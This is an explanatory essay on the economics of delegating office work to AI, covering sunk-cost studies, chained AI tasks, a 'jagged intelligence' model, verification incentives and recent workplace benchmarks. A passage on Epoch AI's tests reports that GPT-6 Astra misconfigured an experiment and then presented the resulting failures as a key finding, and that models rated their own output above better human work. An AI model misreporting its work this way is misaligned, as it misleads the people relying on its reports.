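Van Dijk and colleagues also tested for sunk costs in the study that supplied the logit figures for the Swiss rail pass. The 995 respondents chose a car from a list with prices, decided whether to buy a public transport pass, and then chose how to make up to nine trips. If sunk costs mattered, people who had picked a more expensive car would have used it more, or worried less about the cost of each trip. They did neither, and the estimated effect of the car's price was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

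However, the margin of error is wide. At its upper end, people would make about 1% more trips in a car that cost 10% more, which is close to what Ho and colleagues found for retail prices in both cities, so the Swiss result doesn't rule out a small effect. The Swiss choices were also hypothetical. Respondents "bought" the car a few minutes before they "drove" it, and nobody paid anything.

Van Dijk and colleagues did find that people who had chosen a car reacted less to how long the same trip took by public transport, and that people who had chosen a pass as well as a car reacted less to how long the trip took by car. Their response to the cost of a trip did not change. A clerk who behaved like this would still respond to the fee for an AI letter, but would care less about whether a colleague could answer faster. Here too, cause may run the other way, if people choose a car with their trips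 already in mind.

The strongest evidence against the effect comes from Zambia. *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro, 2007) describes an experiment in which sellers visited about 1,000 households in Lusaka and offered each one Clorin, a chlorine solution that makes water safe to drink, at a randomly chosen price. Households that agreed to buy then got a surprise discount, also random. About two weeks later, the researchers asked the households about their Clorin use and tested their stored water for chlorine.

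This design separates screening from sunk costs. Among households that ended up paying the same, those that had accepted a higher offer used Clorin more. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials on poverty, use among buyers rose by 4% for each 10% increase in the offer price. But among households that had accepted the same offer, those that paid more after the discount did not use it more, and by some estimates they used it less. This held even for households that gave the "sunk-cost" answer to hypothetical questions, which is a reason to be careful with questionnaires like the one about ski trips.

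The screening result also strengthens the main objection to the Singapore study, since it shows that a higher price by itself can select for heavier users.

The Clorin study might have missed an effect that exists elsewhere because a bottle cost about 25 US cents, an amount few people worry much about wasting. Households also seem to have used leftover Clorin for cleaning, so they may not have felt they were wasting it.

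According to Ho and colleagues, Cohen and Dupas found no clear relation in Kenya between what people paid for insecticide-treated bed nets and whether they used them, but checked use only once. Friedman and co-authors found a small and inconsistent sunk-cost effect in a computer-based laboratory experiment. Ho and colleagues suggest that the effect may need high stakes and repeated use, as with a car. AI integration has both, so the car is the better guide, even though the Zambian experiment is the cleaner test.

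### When the person who paid is not the one who chooses

In all these studies, the person who paid, or imagined paying, also decided how much to use the product. In a firm, a clerk may not know whether integration cost $60,000 or $600,000, and she can't regret wasting a sum she doesn't know. If sunk costs affect delegation, they probably do so mainly through the managers who approved the spending.

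Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. The project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a faster and more economical plane. Of 48 students, 41 would pay to complete the remaining 10%. When the company had not yet spent anything, only 10 of 60 would put $1 million into such a plane. Others read about a company they did not run, and 37 of 58 favoured finishing the plane, compared with 2 of 37 when the company had not started. The effect was stronger among people responsible for the money, but it was still substantial among those who were not.

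Students who had already "spent" the money also rated the plane's chance of success higher, at 41% on average compared with 34% among those who had not. A manager who has paid for an AI system may likewise overestimate how well it works. If so, asking her how well AI does a task would not reveal that she delegates too much to it.

Organisational researchers call this pattern *escalation of commitment*, meaning that people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students who felt responsible for an investment that had gone badly put more money into it than students whose choice had gone well put into theirs.

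Deciding whether to finish a project is different from deciding whether to use a finished tool, and it is sometimes right to finish a project that was a mistake to start. If the firm with 100,000 letters has spent $500,000 of its $600,000 and then learns that the project will lose money overall, finishing it costs another $100,000 and saves $550,000 on letters. This reasoning does not apply to the radar question, because the rival's plane is already better and cheaper to run.

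Professional basketball is a closer parallel to using a finished tool. Teams take turns picking new players, so a team gives up more to get a player it picks early. Staw and Hoang found that players picked earlier got more time on court. According to Ho and colleagues, the effect became much smaller when Camerer and Weber later reanalysed the data and accounted for team managers' incentives.

An investment can also make people turn down something better. In another of Arkes and Blumer's questions, the owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A bankrupt competitor then offers to sell the owner a press for $10,000 that is 50% faster than the owner's and costs half as much to run. Of the 64 students told that the owner had bought trucks, 49 would take the offer. Of the 81 told that the owner had bought a press, 43 would, and some of those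 who refused said they already had a good press that had cost a lot.

### Reasons to honour a sunk cost

Some people who seem to be wasting more money on a bad investment have sensible reasons for spending it. Ho and colleagues list several that economists have proposed, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI.

Reputation is one reason people keep using a system they have paid for. A manager who moves letters from AI back to staff six months after launch in effect admits to her superiors that she chose badly. Continuing to use the system may be the right choice for her career even though its errors hurt the firm.

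Another explanation, which Ho and colleagues attribute to McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, among others, is that continuing keeps an option open. A firm that shuts down its integration may have to pay again to restore it, so it can be worth running a mediocre system for a few months if a better model is likely. This justifies keeping the system connected, but not sending it the delicate letters in the meantime, except for a few as a trial.

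Baliga and Ely propose that people use sunk costs as a memory aid. Suppose the manager who approved the $600,000 has left, and her successor can't find the analysis behind it. The size of the sum is some evidence that the manager had good reasons. This evidence loses its value once the firm has its own records of how well AI writes each kind of letter.

A surprise refund would help distinguish these explanations. If the consultant returned half of the fee, the firm's reasons for buying and the chance of a better model next year would stay the same. A successor relying on the original price, or a manager keeping an option open, would delegate as much as before. A manager trying to avoid waste would have less to justify and should delegate less. The refund might also reduce her embarrassment, so it would not fully separate mental accounting from concern for reputation.

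### Testing the effect on AI spending

The Zambian design would work for AI. A supplier would agree integration fees with several hundred firms and then refund half the fee to some of them, chosen by lottery. The supplier would need to tell the firms about the lottery, because they might otherwise take the refund as a sign of a weak product, as the theatregoers may have done with their discount. Every firm would use the same model and pay the same price per token. The researchers would track the share of each kind of task that firms delegated to AI for at least two years, to see whether any difference between the two groups faded. They would also have people do a sample of the delegated tasks, to check whether firms were delegating too much.

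Such a test would need many firms to detect an effect of a few per cent, the size found in Singapore, because firms differ from one another by far more than that. Comparing each firm with its own earlier months, as Ho and colleagues did with cars, would help.

A large firm could run a cheaper version by itself by telling a random half of its customer service teams what the integration had cost. The fee, the system and the letters would be the same for every team, so a difference in delegation could come only from knowing the cost. This would test whether sunk costs influence the people who decide task by task whether to delegate, but it would not measure any pressure from the managers who paid.

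Ho and colleagues advise managers to run a version of the test in their heads by asking how much they would spend on using the system if it had cost nothing to buy. They also suggest removing sunk costs from internal reports that might bias decisions. The firm with the 100,000 letters would then report $3.50 for an AI letter instead of $9.50, with the cost of errors beside it.

Ho and colleagues argue that a seller of equipment or business software should set the initial price fairly high, so that buyers feel a need to justify it and buy more of the services that go with it. Printer companies are usually advised to do the opposite, pricing the printer low and earning the money on ink. An AI supplier that followed Ho and colleagues' advice would charge more for integration and expect to sell more tokens, although with an elasticity as low as 0.048 the extra sales would be modest.

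## One human check for many steps

In the example of the 100,000 letters, the human check cost the firm more than the tokens did. A firm that could check several pieces of work at once would spend less on checking each one, and it might then give AI some work that people do better. This reason to delegate does not depend on what the firm paid for integration.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models this idea mathematically. It treats work as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or she can ask AI to do it, check the result and ask again until it is right, in which case the step is *augmented*. She can also have AI do several steps in a row, using the output of each in the next, and check only the last. The paper calls such a run an *AI chain* and the unchecked steps inside it *automated*. In its example, a data scientist defines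 a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. She might do the first and last steps herself and give the middle three to AI, checking only the draft report.

### What a chain costs

Suppose each attempt at a step takes a person *t* minutes, to write the request and check what comes back, and AI succeeds with probability *q*. She needs 1/*q* attempts on average, so the step takes her *t*/*q* minutes. An attempt at a chain succeeds only if every step in it does. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the average human time for a chain of *n* steps is

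*t*(last step) / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Only the last step's *t* appears, because nobody writes requests for the earlier steps or checks them.

Suppose a clerk has to read a customer's claim (step 1), work out what the policy covers (step 2) and write the reply (step 3). She does step 1 herself. The figures for the other two steps are made up for this example.

| Step | By hand | One attempt with AI | AI's success rate | Average time with AI |
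|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Work out what the policy covers | 10 minutes | 9 minutes | 80% | 11.25 minutes |
| 3. Write the reply | 20 minutes | 12 minutes | 90% | 13.3 minutes |

If she decides on each step separately, she looks up the policy herself, because that takes her 10 minutes, compared with 11.25 using AI, and gives the reply to AI. The two steps together take 23.3 minutes. If AI does both and she checks only the reply, they take 12/0.72, or 16.7 minutes. Giving AI the lookup too saves her 6.7 minutes a letter, even though she does that step faster herself.

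Chaining is faster because step 2 no longer needs its own request and check. The only drawback is that more attempts fail, which raises the average time from 13.3 to 16.7 minutes. Step 2 therefore adds 3.3 minutes, compared with 10 by hand. Chaining remains faster until AI's success rate on step 2 falls below about 57%, so she should hand the step over even if AI gets it wrong two times in five.

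This makes over-delegation harder to detect. Auditors who compared people with AI one step at a time would find that the clerk is faster at looking up policies, and would count every delegated look-up as a mistake. For chained work, they have to compare the whole sequence, including the errors that reach customers.

The check is a fixed cost of the chain because it takes 12 minutes whether the chain covers two steps or five. The clerk repeats it for every letter and every failed attempt, so it is not a sunk cost.

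Integration still matters, because it makes chains of delegated steps possible. A clerk who has to find the right page of the policy and paste it into a chatbot has already done much of step 2. Once the system can read the policy records itself, the firm can add step 2 to the letter-writing it already delegates, without adding a check. A firm's first AI project can thus make neighbouring steps easier to delegate later.

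Chains can't grow without limit, because each new step multiplies the average human time by 1/*q*. The table shows this time if one attempt takes 12 minutes.

| Steps in the chain | AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time | AI succeeds at each step 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 minutes | 12.1 minutes |
| 5 | 20.3 minutes | 12.6 minutes |
| 10 | 34.4 minutes | 13.3 minutes |
| 20 | 98.7 minutes | 14.7 minutes |

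At 90% reliability, the second step adds 1.5 minutes and the twentieth adds almost 10. At 99%, the twentieth step adds about nine seconds. As AI becomes more reliable, adding a step to an existing chain adds very little time, so most steps that take a person a few minutes become worth adding.

### The step in the middle

A chain can even include a step that would not be worth adding by itself. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps.

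| Step | By hand | One attempt with AI | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If the units are minutes, choosing the better option for each step separately gives the first two steps to a person and the last to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three, the total is 15.6 minutes. AI completes all three steps only about one time in four, but each attempt takes only four minutes of the person's time.

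AI is weakest at the middle step. Chaining that step with the last one alone takes 14.8 minutes, compared with 10.4 if a person does the middle step by hand. The middle step goes to AI only because it lies between the first step, which takes a person 25 minutes, and the check at the end.

Suppose a manager notices that AI fails at the middle step 70% of the time and gives that six-minute step back to a person. This breaks the chain, so a person also has to do the first step by hand or check it separately, and the total rises by almost 20 minutes, back to 35.4. This is one way delegation can become hard to reverse without anyone having made a mistake. Reversing it is harder still if the firm has meanwhile reorganised its jobs around chains, because an automated step in the model requires no skill from anyone and the firm can stop hiring for it.

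Demirer and colleagues also prove that if AI becomes more reliable at any of the three steps, the middle step may move from the person to AI, but never the other way. They hold the rest of the workflow and all time requirements fixed, so a firm that finds a faster way to do the step by hand could still give it back to a person.

Better AI can also abruptly change which steps a firm should delegate. In a two-step example, AI quality is a number between 0 and 1. AI's success rate is that number on the easy step and its 11th power on the hard step. Below 0.5, the firm does best to use no AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, it should delegate only the easy step, and small improvements save it little. Above about 0.92, it should chain both steps under one human check. A model update that just crosses this threshold could therefore justify delegating the hard step, even though AI still fails at it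 more than half the time.

These calculations count only human time. Demirer and colleagues set the cost of running AI at zero, as under flat pricing. They say a charge for each use would not change the forces in the model, but it would change some of the answers. The three-step chain needs 3.9 attempts on average. If each attempt used $5 of tokens, one good result would cost $19.50, and the firm would have to weigh that against the 20 minutes of staff time saved.

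### Why the order of the steps matters

The order of the steps in a workflow can determine whether AI saves time. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. Each good step takes a person 8 minutes by hand. With AI, one attempt takes 6 minutes and succeeds 70% of the time, so getting a success takes 8.6 minutes on average. If the good and bad steps alternate, the firm should use no AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two good steps come one after the other, AI can do both with a single check in an average of 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 by hand, and the total falls to 24.2.

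In the model, the order of steps is fixed, but a firm that is rewriting its procedures to integrate AI can sometimes change it. For example, it could move a manager's approval from the middle of a process to the end, so that the steps before it form one chain. This would make it cheaper to delegate each step in the chain.

### Evidence from 872 occupations

Demirer and colleagues test whether people already use AI in the pattern that the model predicts. They start with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. To identify tasks that AI could help with, they use labels collected by Eloundou and co-authors, for which human annotators judged whether a language model would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. To find out where people actually use AI, they use 2025 data from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches Claude conversations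 to O\*NET tasks.

O\*NET doesn't record the order in which people do their tasks, so the researchers asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to put each occupation's tasks into the most plausible order. They then repeated parts of the analysis on 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management, whose steps practitioners had documented in order. These processes have no AI labels, so the researchers gave each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task. The matching is rough, and with it AI does only 4% of the steps, compared with 13% in O\*NET.

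Their first test measures runs of consecutive tasks done with AI, which averaged 1.45 tasks across the occupations. The researchers compared these runs with 1,000 versions of the data in which they shuffled the order of tasks within each occupation, and another 1,000 in which they swapped tasks between similar occupations. The real runs were longer in both comparisons. The same was true of the documented business processes, where the average run was 1.16 steps. But an average of 1.45 means more than half of the runs contained a single task, so there was little chaining to observe.

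A run of adjacent tasks also may not be a chain. The data show that people used Claude for two neighbouring tasks, but not that one person had AI do both and checked only the second. Two people could have done them in separate conversations and checked each one. The test therefore supports the claim that AI use clusters, but provides little evidence about whether a shared check is the reason.

The second test is closer to the clerk's decision. It checks whether people are more likely to use AI for a task if they also use it for the task just before or after. O\*NET groups similar tasks from different occupations, such as analysing research data, which let the researchers compare 10,708 tasks with similar ones elsewhere. AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the neighbouring task on one side. The difference falls to between 4 and 6 points in comparisons within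 the same family of occupations or the same type of task, which is still sizeable given that AI does only 13% of tasks overall. AI use two tasks away made no clear difference in those stricter comparisons.

Some occupations use more AI than others, so their tasks would have more AI-using neighbours in any order. To account for this, the researchers shuffled the tasks within each occupation and ran the test again. Immediate neighbours had a stronger effect in the real order than in the shuffled ones, so heavy AI use in some occupations can't explain all of it. The effect could still have other explanations. For example, a person who already has Claude open for one task may use it for the next out of convenience, and check both.

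The third test is whether AI does less of the work when the tasks it could help with are scattered. The researchers measure scatter with an *empirical fragmentation index*, the number of separate pieces of work divided by the number of steps. A five-step workflow where AI could help with no steps has an index of 5/5, or 1. If AI could help with two adjacent steps, these could form one chain, which leaves four pieces and an index of 0.8. If the two steps are not adjacent, the index stays at 1. They then compare workflows in which AI could help with the same share of steps.

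In the 525 documented process groups, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with a statistically significant fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI. In the 872 occupations, the estimates were between −0.01 and −0.09 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although an earlier version of the paper had reported the pattern there too. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect appears where practitioners recorded the order of steps and not where a language model guessed it. That is plausible, but the documented processes have much poorer data on AI use, so neither dataset measures both step order and AI use well.

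The guessed order is less of a problem for the other two tests. The researchers tried ten differently worded prompts. Any two of the resulting orders agreed on about 80% of task pairs on average, and the conclusions stayed the same. A more serious limitation is that the data on use come from a single supplier and from 2025, when AI agents were much weaker. Chains are probably longer now, and the Claude Code sessions that turn one prompt into a whole blog post look much like them.

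Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects. An insurer could test for a causal effect by letting all its clerks use AI to look up policies but connecting AI to letter-writing in only a random half of its teams. If clerks in those teams then delegated more look-ups than clerks in the other teams, the connection would be the cause. Recording how many times they checked each letter would show whether they were doing fewer checks or merely using the tool that was open.

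### What the last check can miss

In the model, the person keeps trying until the work is right, so her check at the end catches every error made along the way. A real check may miss some of them. If AI misreads the policy and then writes a clear, polite letter based on that misreading, the clerk may see nothing wrong.

Suppose her check catches all the writing errors but only half of the policy errors. She now accepts 81% of attempts instead of 72%, and the average time per letter falls from 16.7 to 14.8 minutes because she sends out some bad letters instead of redoing them. One accepted letter in nine now misstates the policy. If she would have made no such errors herself, delegating saves her 8.5 minutes per letter, but correcting the wrong letters cancels that saving if each takes about 77 minutes to put right. In a letter to a customer who is threatening to sue, a misread policy would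 cost the firm far more than that.

In the rule for when delegation is worthwhile, a chain lowers *h*, the time a person spends checking, and can raise *p*, the chance that an error gets through. A firm that measures only time will see the drop in *h* but miss any rise in *p*.

The clerk could check the policy as well as the letter. Demirer and colleagues note that checking might take more work as the chain gets longer, but that chaining would still be worthwhile as long as the extra checking took less work than doing the added step separately. In the claims example, the clerk can spend up to 4.8 extra minutes per attempt on the policy before the chain loses its advantage. A full check of step 2 would probably take longer, since writing the request and checking the answer for that step alone took her nine minutes.

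*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), another theoretical paper, assumes that checking takes more effort the deeper it goes. A quick look finds the obvious errors, and finding the rest means redoing the work, consulting outside sources or asking an expert. If that is right, a quick check at the end of a chain is most likely to catch mistakes in the last step and least likely to catch those that an early step has hidden. The saving also depends on the clerk making the check every time and still knowing the policies well enough to notice an error.

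The calculation also assumes that the steps fail independently, which can make the chain look worse than it is. If AI tends to fail at the policy and the reply on the same difficult letters, fewer attempts fail in total. In the extreme case, the chain succeeds 80% of the time instead of 72%, and takes 15 minutes instead of 16.7. A clerk can often correct one wrong sentence without starting again, which the formula leaves out.

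The larger risk is that a second attempt fails for the same reason as the first. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but if AI misreads an unusual clause once, it may misread it every time. Suppose repeating never helps, and the clerk does a step by hand whenever AI fails at it, or both steps when the chain fails. If she gives up after one attempt, the chain takes 20.4 minutes on average and separate steps take 24, so the chain saves about half as much time as the formula gives. If she tries three times before giving up, the chain takes 27.1 minutes and separate steps take 26.4. The chain is slower in this case because it fails more often and each failure wastes more of her time.

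A firm could find out where AI goes wrong by recording why attempts fail, but chaining steps together makes that harder. A clerk who rejects a letter may not know whether the AI misread the policy or wrote the letter badly, and usually has no reason to find out if a new attempt looks fine. After a year, the insurer may know how often clerks reject letters but not that AI misreads one policy in five.

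## Deciding without knowing which tasks suit AI

A clerk who rejects bad letters without knowing what went wrong learns roughly how good AI is on average, but not whether to trust it with the next letter. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* works out what someone in her position should do.

In the model, tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together, and AI has the right answer at points scattered along it. Between two points, AI estimates the best answer from the answers on either side. It is reliable close to a point and weakest in the middle of a wide gap, so it can do one task well and fail at another that looks much the same. The user knows AI's average error but not where the gaps are.

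### One rule for every letter

Her decision depends on a ratio that the paper calls *R*:

*R* = the error a task can tolerate / AI's average error

The tolerable error is the amount at which AI's work is worth as much as the person's. Suppose using AI to write a letter saves the clerk time worth £10 to the insurer, but AI's extra errors cost an average of £8 a letter. Then *R* is 10/8, or 1.25.

If the clerk delegates every letter, the insurer gains an average of 1 − 1/*R* of that £10 per letter, which here is 0.2, or £2. Because she can't tell which letters suit AI, she delegates all of them if *R* is above 1 and none if it is below 1. The paper calls her a "blind" user.

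An informed clerk can see how large AI's error will be on each letter, and delegates only the letters where it is tolerable. In the model, when *R* is 1.25, she delegates about 71% of letters and the insurer gains about £4 per letter on average, twice what it gains with a blind clerk. The blind clerk delegates every letter, and the insurer loses nearly £7 on each of the additional 29%. Over 100,000 letters, not knowing where AI is weak costs the insurer about £200,000.

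The paper's formulas give these results for other values of *R*. The gains are shares of the value of an error-free AI letter.

| *R* | Blind clerk delegates | Average gain | Informed clerk delegates | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Nothing | 0 | 52% | 0.28 |
| 1 | Either all or nothing | 0 | 61% | 0.34 |
| 1.25 | Everything | 0.20 | 71% | 0.40 |
| 2 | Everything | 0.50 | 88% | 0.55 |

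Knowing where AI is weak is worth most when AI and the clerk are about equally good on average. At an *R* of 2, this knowledge adds only 0.05, or 50p a letter. A firm can sometimes buy part of it, for example with software that estimates how likely each draft is to be wrong and passes the doubtful ones to a person. At an *R* of 1.25, the insurer should pay up to £2 a letter for software that did this perfectly.

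Integration can push *R* past 1. Suppose that before integration the clerk had to paste documents into a chatbot, which took £3 of her time per letter. An error-free AI letter was worth only £7 more than her own, so *R* was 7/8 and she wrote every letter herself. Integration saves the £3, *R* rises to 1.25, and she gives AI every letter, including the 29% she would do better to write. A small reduction in marginal cost has moved a whole category of work to AI. She would have made the same decision if integration had been free.

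Few people know this little. Even a clerk who can't tell where AI is weak usually knows which letters are delicate, and *R* falls as errors become more expensive. The insurer in the earlier example saved £8.40 on each letter. AI's extra errors cost it £4 on a routine letter and £40 on a letter to a customer who was threatening to sue, so *R* is 2.1 for the first kind and 0.21 for the second. A separate rule for each kind would avoid the most expensive mistakes, even if nobody learned more about AI.

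### Why good test scores mislead

A firm that must estimate *R* before it buys will probably rely on test scores, which can make AI look better than it will be in use. The paper compares AI's knowledge to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of a walk across is on the long ones, so the span a walker is on averages 6.8 metres. Similarly, more tasks fall in AI's wide gaps than in its narrow ones.

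A test with one question per gap misses this. If the points lie at random, AI's average error in use is twice the average error on such a test. A firm whose test gives an *R* of 1.6 would adopt AI, but its actual *R* would be 0.8. Delegating every task would then lose the firm an average of 0.25 per task, or £2.50 a letter in the example.

Clerks who notice this may still delegate, because AI saves them effort. Suppose that effort is worth 0.25 to a clerk. She then delegates whenever 1 − 1/*R* is at least −0.25, or *R* is at least 0.8. The insurer wants her to delegate only when *R* is at least 1. When *R* is between 0.8 and 1, she delegates everything and the insurer loses on average.

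The 0.25 must include only effort that burdens the clerk and not the insurer, such as the tedium of writing the same apology forty times a day. If AI frees the clerk to answer more customers, the insurer gains too, and the £10 already includes that gain.

A dislike of writing does much less harm when the clerk can see where AI is weak. An informed clerk with the same dislike would delegate 61% of letters at an *R* of 0.8, instead of the 52% that suit AI. The extra letters are only slightly unsuitable, and they cost the insurer about 11p per letter on average, compared with £2.50 for the blind clerk. An insurer that wants to reduce over-delegation would therefore gain more from helping clerks see where AI fails than from making the work less tedious.

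### Working by hand, checking AI or trusting it

So far, the clerk has used AI's letters without checking them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* also lets the worker choose how much effort to put into checking. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. She gains when the task succeeds, loses when it fails, and dislikes effort. The institution gains and loses more from the result than she does, but bears only part of the burden of her effort.

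The worker's best choice is always one of three. She works by hand if she is fast but poor at spotting AI's errors. She delegates without checking if she is slow and poor at spotting errors. If she is good enough at spotting errors, she delegates and checks. Delegation is again all or nothing, because each task she delegates adds the same amount to her payoff. A slight difference in skill can therefore determine whether a worker does everything by hand or delegates everything.

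The paper's illustrative settings show how this can harm the institution. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and AI succeeds 65% of the time. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution, which bears 30% of the cost of her effort. Suppose the task takes 3 units of effort by hand. The table gives the best choice for each of three workers, who differ only in how well they check AI's work, and compares it with doing the task by hand.

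| The worker's best choice | Chance of success | Worker's gain | Institution's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI (she can't spot its errors) | 65% | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| A light check that catches 20% of AI's errors | 70% | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| A fuller check that catches 56% of them | 80% | +2.4 | +1.8 |

All three workers are better off delegating. The institution gains only from the third, who does better with AI than either she or AI would do alone. The second worker's output is still worse than it was before she had AI, even though she checks what AI produces, so a manager who sees her checking might wrongly think that the problem is solved.

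Better AI can make this worse for a time. Suppose a fast worker can't spot AI's errors, and doing a task by hand takes her 1 unit of effort and succeeds 75% of the time. If AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating would lose her 1.4 units through the lower success rate, so she works by hand. If a new model succeeds 70% of the time, delegating would lose her only 0.7 units, so she switches. Her success rate falls to 70%, and the institution loses 1 unit per task because AI has improved. The loss disappears when AI reaches 75%.

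*Delegation and Verification Under AI* also applies its model to one clinician from a dataset on reading chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 of 38 cases. With AI's output on screen, the clinician matched them in 15 cases and took about a third less time. AI alone matched them in 14 cases. The paper's model implies that the clinician caught about 9% of AI's errors. The two-case difference could easily be chance, so the example shows how to estimate the model's terms but isn't evidence that AI makes clinicians worse.

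The paper finds that paying for checks the institution can observe leads more workers to check and shrinks the range in which quality falls. The reward has to be for useful checks, since an insurer that pays for clicks on an "approved" button will get more clicks but not necessarily more careful review.

### Can people tell where AI is weak?

Experiments suggest that people's beliefs about AI guide what they delegate, but that those beliefs change too slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants decided whether to delegate grammar, travel and visual tasks to AI. Those who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were much more likely to delegate. New evidence about its accuracy moved their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

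A clerk who learns like this will trust a poor system for too long and be slow to trust a better one. People with more general trust in automation delegated more, but knowledge of AI had no reliable effect on how much people delegated. A general course on AI may therefore do little to change what clerks hand over, although we can't tell from the experiment whether it would help them pick the right tasks.

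*Delegation and Verification Under AI* cites earlier studies in which workers relied more on AI's advice for harder and less predictable tasks, even where AI was less accurate. An insurance clerk who does this gives AI the unusual claims and writes the routine replies herself, which is the opposite of what the insurer needs.

People do have views about which tasks AI should do. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked the same people about tasks in nine areas of life and work. They trusted AI least with mental health and emotional support. They also judged separately how much of the work AI should do, how closely a person should stay involved and who should have the final say. The study did not test whether these preferences match what AI does well. Still, few people seem to want a single rule for every task, so if a firm has one, it probably came from the way the firm set up its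 work.

### How well AI does office work now

The research group Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work, using the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. The paper still counts a score of 65% as a failed task, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worse on open-ended ones that needed judgement.

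GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the final write-up might well have believed it.

Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch AI's employee standard, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. A firm choosing between them on that index could not foresee the gap. Models also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking AI which tasks it should take is unreliable.

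This is one small research organisation whose work is unusually hard to specify, but AI's ability also varies across more ordinary office work. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers tasks in simulated companies, scored only on the final state of the company's data. The best score was 65% in finance, 46% in customer support and 43% in human resources, and a different model came first in each. Zapier sells automation software, so it has an interest in the subject, though a vendor would not want to make AI look worse than it is. An insurer that integrates the best model for finance and then uses it in every department will get a weaker model than it could have had in some of them.

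The same unevenness appears among specialists' tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra leads a benchmark of 206 professional tasks but does badly at software engineering. Lee found a similar pattern for its predecessor in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, where it ranked first overall and in maths but three points behind Fable 5.1 on software.

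### A rule that is wrong today may be right next year

All these scores will soon be out of date. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI completes a real freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or a web app, as well as a paid professional did. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to that standard when the index began and 15.8% in later results. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that this increase took eight months. Anthropic has since replaced Claude Fable 5, the model that scored 15.8%.

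Epoch AI similarly tested AI on its tasks, then partly automated one that AI could do and kept those it failed. In February, one of its researchers tried to automate his own job, and AI failed at every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* gives his forecast that AI has a 5% chance of succeeding at one of them, turning supplied data into an article worth publishing, by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around the start of 2029. By October, Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step.

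Progress of this kind can turn over-delegation into good practice. For example, the insurer with an *R* of 0.8 loses an average of £2.50 a letter when its clerks delegate everything. If a new model halves AI's average error, *R* doubles to 1.6 and delegating everything gains the insurer an average of £3.75 a letter.

This doesn't justify delegating too early, because the insurer could avoid the loss by keeping the letters with people until the better AI model arrives. Its *R* may also rise more slowly than test scores. As AI improves, firms tend to give it harder work, where errors are more expensive. And in the model, a general improvement shrinks all the gaps by the same proportion, so the wide ones remain wide compared with the rest. Even at an *R* of 2, people should do 12% of the tasks.

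A careful firm can make the opposite mistake and delegate too little. Clerks who avoid AI for certain tasks get no evidence about how well it does them now, so they may go on avoiding it long after it has caught up. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* shows that an improvement can have no effect if it is limited to tasks that users avoid and that differ from the ones they delegate. The insurer can prevent this by having each new model draft a sample of the delicate letters its clerks are writing anyway, and comparing the two versions before sending either.

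## Habit and default rules

The clerks in the earlier examples compare using AI with writing a letter themselves, even if they misjudge the comparison. A clerk who has given AI forty letters a day for a year may no longer make that comparison. This is *habit*: once someone has made the same choice many times in the same setting, the setting is enough to start the action. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) cites Goodwin's 1977 argument that travellers don't decide afresh each morning whether to take the car or the bus, and probably reconsider only after a large change.

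A clerk who gives letters to AI out of habit may miss a rise in its fee or a letter where a mistake would be expensive, though a clerk who weighs costs would take the letter back in either case. Repetition alone doesn't prove habit, because a commuter may take the same train for ten years because it suits them. Habit also saves time. If deciding whether to use AI takes half a minute per letter, a clerk with forty letters a day spends 20 minutes on it, and most of those letters would go to AI anyway.

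### How habitual travellers choose

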